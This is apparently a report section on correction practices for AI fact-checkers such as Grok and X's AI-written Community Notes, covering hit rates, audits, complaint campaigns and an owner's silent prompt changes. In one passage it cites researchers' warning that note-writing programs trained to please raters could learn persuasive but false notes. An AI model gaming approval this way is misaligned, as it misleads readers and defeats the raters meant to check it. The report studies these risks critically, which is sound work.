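SpaceXAI already rechecks AI output on this scale elsewhere on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Community Writer, a program that drafts Community Notes. In June 2026 it proposed notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day. It reviewed its notes after one hour and three hours for possible improvements, and it checked new ratings every 60 seconds and deleted notes that seemed likely to fail. One of the signals it uses to find posts is users asking "@grok is this true?" underneath. Since the company already treats that question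 as a reason to check the post, it could also treat it as a reason to recheck Grok's answer.

### Publishers that corrected their AI

News organizations that publish AI-written text have had to decide whether to treat its errors as their own. Bloomberg, the financial news company, began adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed a summary after publication, and reported that Bloomberg had added notices about the errors.

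Bloomberg corrected its AI summaries as it would have corrected a reporter's work, although it could have said that readers knew a machine had written them. The comparison with Grok isn't perfect, because Bloomberg could see a mistake by comparing the summary with the correct article beside it, while Grok's operator often has to find out what is true.

Politico, an American political news site, lost an arbitration case after it published AI text outside its normal procedures. During the 2024 Democratic convention, it ran AI-written "Live Summaries" prominently on its homepage. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that an arbitrator found they had appeared "without human editing, outside the normal content system". The arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union (NewsGuild, *POLITICO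 journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025).

According to NewsGuild, that contract required human oversight of AI tools and compliance with journalistic ethics. The ruling therefore enforced a promise that Politico had made but xAI has not. United Campus Workers of Georgia's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* reports that in 2026 Politico agreed not to revive the summaries and to shut down another tool that wrote reports for subscribers.

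Some fact-checkers run chatbots too. Brazil's Aos Fatos has FátimaGPT, and Snopes has FactBot. Both draw on their organization's published articles, so staff who correct an article also correct the material behind later answers. These bots offer a much narrower service than Grok because they have little to offer on a video that nobody has checked yet. But they are a good model for handling recurring claims, and an operator could use its own corrected verdicts in the same way.

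Most proposals for AI companies address what happens before an error. In CJR's *AI companies have a news problem* (2024), former Twitter policy official Anika Collier Navaroli urges the companies to hire trained journalists, give them real authority and tell the public how they make decisions about news. *Asking Grok* suggests that Grok's replies refer to existing Community Notes. Neither proposes that operators publish their own corrections, although journalists with the authority Navaroli describes would be well placed to write them.

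### AI-written Community Notes

The largest experiment in combining AI fact-checking with human approval is on X itself. Since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run programs that write Community Notes. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A new program writes practice notes. X examines the latest 50 to see whether the links work, whether the language is abusive and whether a model trained on past ratings expects readers to find the notes helpful.
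2. X gives the program posts that users have asked about. Those with the most requests go into a small feed that averages 428 posts a day, while the largest feed has more than 24,000.
3. The program proposes notes, which X labels as AI-generated for raters.
4. Human contributors rate them, and the usual rule determines which ones X displays.
5. Programs with better records may submit more notes.

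X measures that record with a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

The hit rate leaves out notes that too few people have rated. Suppose raters find 18 of a program's 100 notes helpful and 8 unhelpful, and don't agree about the rest. Its hit rate is 10% (18 minus 8, out of 100), which allows 50 notes a day. A rate of 20% allows 500. The limit therefore keeps a program that writes many poor notes from writing many more.

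The AI share of helpful notes soon rose well above January's 18%. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, SpaceXAI's own writer produced 52%. That month, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no proposal from a human.

Raters seem to like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but close to zero among right-leaning ones.

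X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but that comparison is misleading. X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject on which Grok has also made serious mistakes.

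A note rated helpful isn't necessarily true. Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that programs trained to please raters could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, and worry that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. Requiring raters' approval catches some errors. CJR found an AI note from 2025 that called Donald Trump, the sitting president, a "private citizen", and raters kept it from appearing. But the requirement can't stop an unapproved draft from spreading, as the one that misdated MSNBC's Boston footage did.

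SpaceXAI's writer now has an automatic check for that sort of mistake. If a note says that a picture or video is old, the program compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources, and rejects the note unless a source contains exactly the same image. The Boston draft should have failed this check. Miller and colleagues describe the check only for notes, but if it had been applied to Grok's replies, it could have stopped Grok from saying that the altered picture of Musk at dinner was real.

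Human raters are too slow to approve Grok's replies before they appear, but they could approve corrections. An AI program could draft a note on a false reply, and raters could decide whether X displays it. In June raters approved the Community Writer's notes on about 130 posts a day, more than the 80 corrections that would remain after the ranking above. X would have to start showing raters Grok's replies, since Community Notes rarely deal with replies now.

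CJR reports that the bot behind the Boston draft acknowledged its error by showing a screenshot of its wrong note and giving the right year. Anyone who had seen the original screenshot could recognize what the bot was correcting.

### Practice by practice

Some professional fact-checking practices suit an AI assistant unchanged, but others are meant for publishers that release a small number of articles, chosen by an editor, to readers they can't identify.

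| Practice | Does it carry over? | What it would mean for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Named sources | As it is | Every verdict names or links to its main evidence |
| Abstention | In changed form | The assistant declines publicly, says what it looked for and needs more confidence before it endorses an accusation |
| Labelled corrections | As it is | A label on the false reply gives the error, the right information and the cause |
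| Public log | In changed form | A searchable database replaces a page of notes |
| Notices to those exposed | In changed form | The operator messages readers about serious errors and relies on labels for the rest |
| Appeals | In changed form | An automatic recheck comes first, then a person with the power to overrule the assistant |
| Outside audit | In changed form | Auditors recheck a random sample of verdicts and don't just inspect policies |
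| Asking the speaker before publication | Not at all | The speaker gets a fast appeal afterwards |

Naming sources should be the easiest practice to adopt, since it may only require changing the prompt. Abstention works differently for an assistant because, unlike an editor, it has to decline in public.

Labelling corrections is the most important practice to carry over, and it needs no new principle. Without a label, readers would have to find the correction in a log, which few people will visit, and a successful appeal would change nothing for the next reader. The original wording should stay readable unless it defames a private person.

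Operators could model their correction logs on The Journal's *FactCheck*, an Irish service that keeps its corrections policy and a running list of corrections and updates on one page. Brautović and colleagues suggest that every correction should give the date, the type of error, who was responsible and a brief explanation. But 80 corrections a day come to about 29,000 a year, too many for anyone to read through, so an operator's log would need a search box where someone could enter a post's address and see whether Grok had withdrawn a verdict on it. The log should leave out the names of private people so that it doesn't become an index of false accusations.

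The log could also serve as the list of withdrawn verdicts that Grok checks before it answers. SpaceXAI's writer already makes a similar check before it submits a note. It compares the draft with its 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or that it deleted because of their ratings, and drops the draft if it repeats a specific mistake.

Outside audits would have to change the most. Assessors can learn a lot about a small fact-checking organization by reading its policies and a few of its articles. For Grok, they would learn more from a random sample of its verdicts.

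If auditors recheck 1,000 verdicts a month and find that 50 are false, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. If only five of those 50 carry a correction, the operator is correcting about 10% of its errors. The sample has to include replies that the operator has since deleted, so auditors would need access to non-public records. NewsGuard's quarterly tests show that regular outside checks are feasible, but they use false claims that researchers chose, so they can't measure either rate.

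### Organized false complaints

Once a complaint can change a public verdict, people will complain about verdicts that are right. Supporters of a politician could send thousands of objections to a reply that calls the politician's figure false. If Grok or its operator gives in, the supporters get an official-looking correction to share. Brautović and colleagues report a related concern among some European fact-checkers, who argue that making corrections more visible would expose them to attacks on their reputation.

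The simplest defence against mass complaints is to treat all objections to a verdict as one appeal. Five thousand objections may justify an earlier review, but they are not evidence that the verdict was wrong. The reviewer should change it only if someone supplies evidence that the first check missed, such as a document or an earlier copy of a picture.

X gives less weight to requests from unreliable users when it chooses posts for note-writers. According to Miller and colleagues, it scores users who request notes on how their earlier requests turned out. A group that keeps flagging accurate posts should gradually lose influence. The same method could help an operator decide which appeals to read first.

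Prioritizing review requests by the requester's past record would work badly as the only method. A shopkeeper with photographs of a flooded street has probably never appealed before, while a practised activist may have an excellent record. The person whose statement Grok judged should therefore get a review regardless of past requests. An operator can confirm who that is because the verdict appears under that person's post.

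Deciding corrections by vote would also be risky. Community Notes requires agreement between opposing sides, which protects it from a campaign by one of them. But on a bitter political question the two sides may never agree, and a false verdict would then stand. Raters could still approve routine corrections, such as the date of a video, while trained staff decided disputed ones and published their reasons.

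### When the owner dislikes the answer

An AI assistant's owner is more dangerous than a crowd of complainants, because the owner doesn't need to persuade anybody. On 17 June 2025, days after a gunman killed the Democratic state legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in Minnesota, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly". Serrano reports in *'Major Fail'* that Grok added that left-wing violence was rising and that surveys showed both sides increasingly justifying violence.

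Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that he was working on it. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it said it didn't fully agree and that its analysis relied on academic and think-tank data. In another reply quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok*, it cited Reuters and the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

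Grok's original statement about right-wing violence was accurate. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that it had been true since at least 2001. Musk gave no figures to dispute it in his reply.

The New York Times later tested how xAI's instructions had affected Grok's political answers. Reporters gave Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent. With the 6 July prompt, which told it to give politically incorrect answers, it replied that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

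This isn't a clean before-and-after test of Musk's promise, because the May version didn't give the answer that had annoyed him in June, and Grok can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. The wider pattern more clearly shows the owner's influence, which was considerable but imprecise. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right and about a third to the left.

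Musk has also described changing an opinion as fixing an error. Here & Now (2025) reported that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Both answers are opinions, not factual errors. A company may decide which opinions its product expresses, as a newspaper does with its editorials, but it shouldn't present a change of opinion as a correction.

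A duty to publish proper corrections would make it harder for owners like Musk to change an assistant's answers quietly, even if they called the changes corrections. Without such a duty, xAI could already change Grok's answers by editing the prompt. To correct the June answer properly, xAI would have had to label it, say what was wrong, cite better evidence and enter the change in a public log. Researchers who study political violence could then have checked the claim. Because xAI changed the prompt silently, they had nothing to check until reporters reconstructed the change.

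An owner could still publish a false correction, so operators would need a few further rules:

- Whoever asks for a correction can't be the person who approves it.
- An owner's complaint needs the same evidence as anyone else's.
- The original verdict stays readable, so that people can compare the two.
- Outside auditors recheck a sample of corrections as well as a sample of verdicts.

Auditors could also ask two versions of the model the same questions. The Decoder reports that xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without the public bot's instructions, and that this version gave much more neutral answers to the political questions. A difference between the versions would show where the company's instructions had changed the answer, though not which version was right. Readers can't be expected to notice this themselves, since people in He and colleagues' experiments mostly followed a chatbot's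 verdict even when they could tell which way it leaned.

The rules should still let owners request corrections. In the same month as the dispute about political violence, Musk told Grok that a screenshot of him insulting Katie Miller was fake, and he was right. A reviewer could have confirmed that from X's records. In the dispute about political violence, the reviewer would have asked Musk for evidence and left Grok's answer unchanged if he had none.
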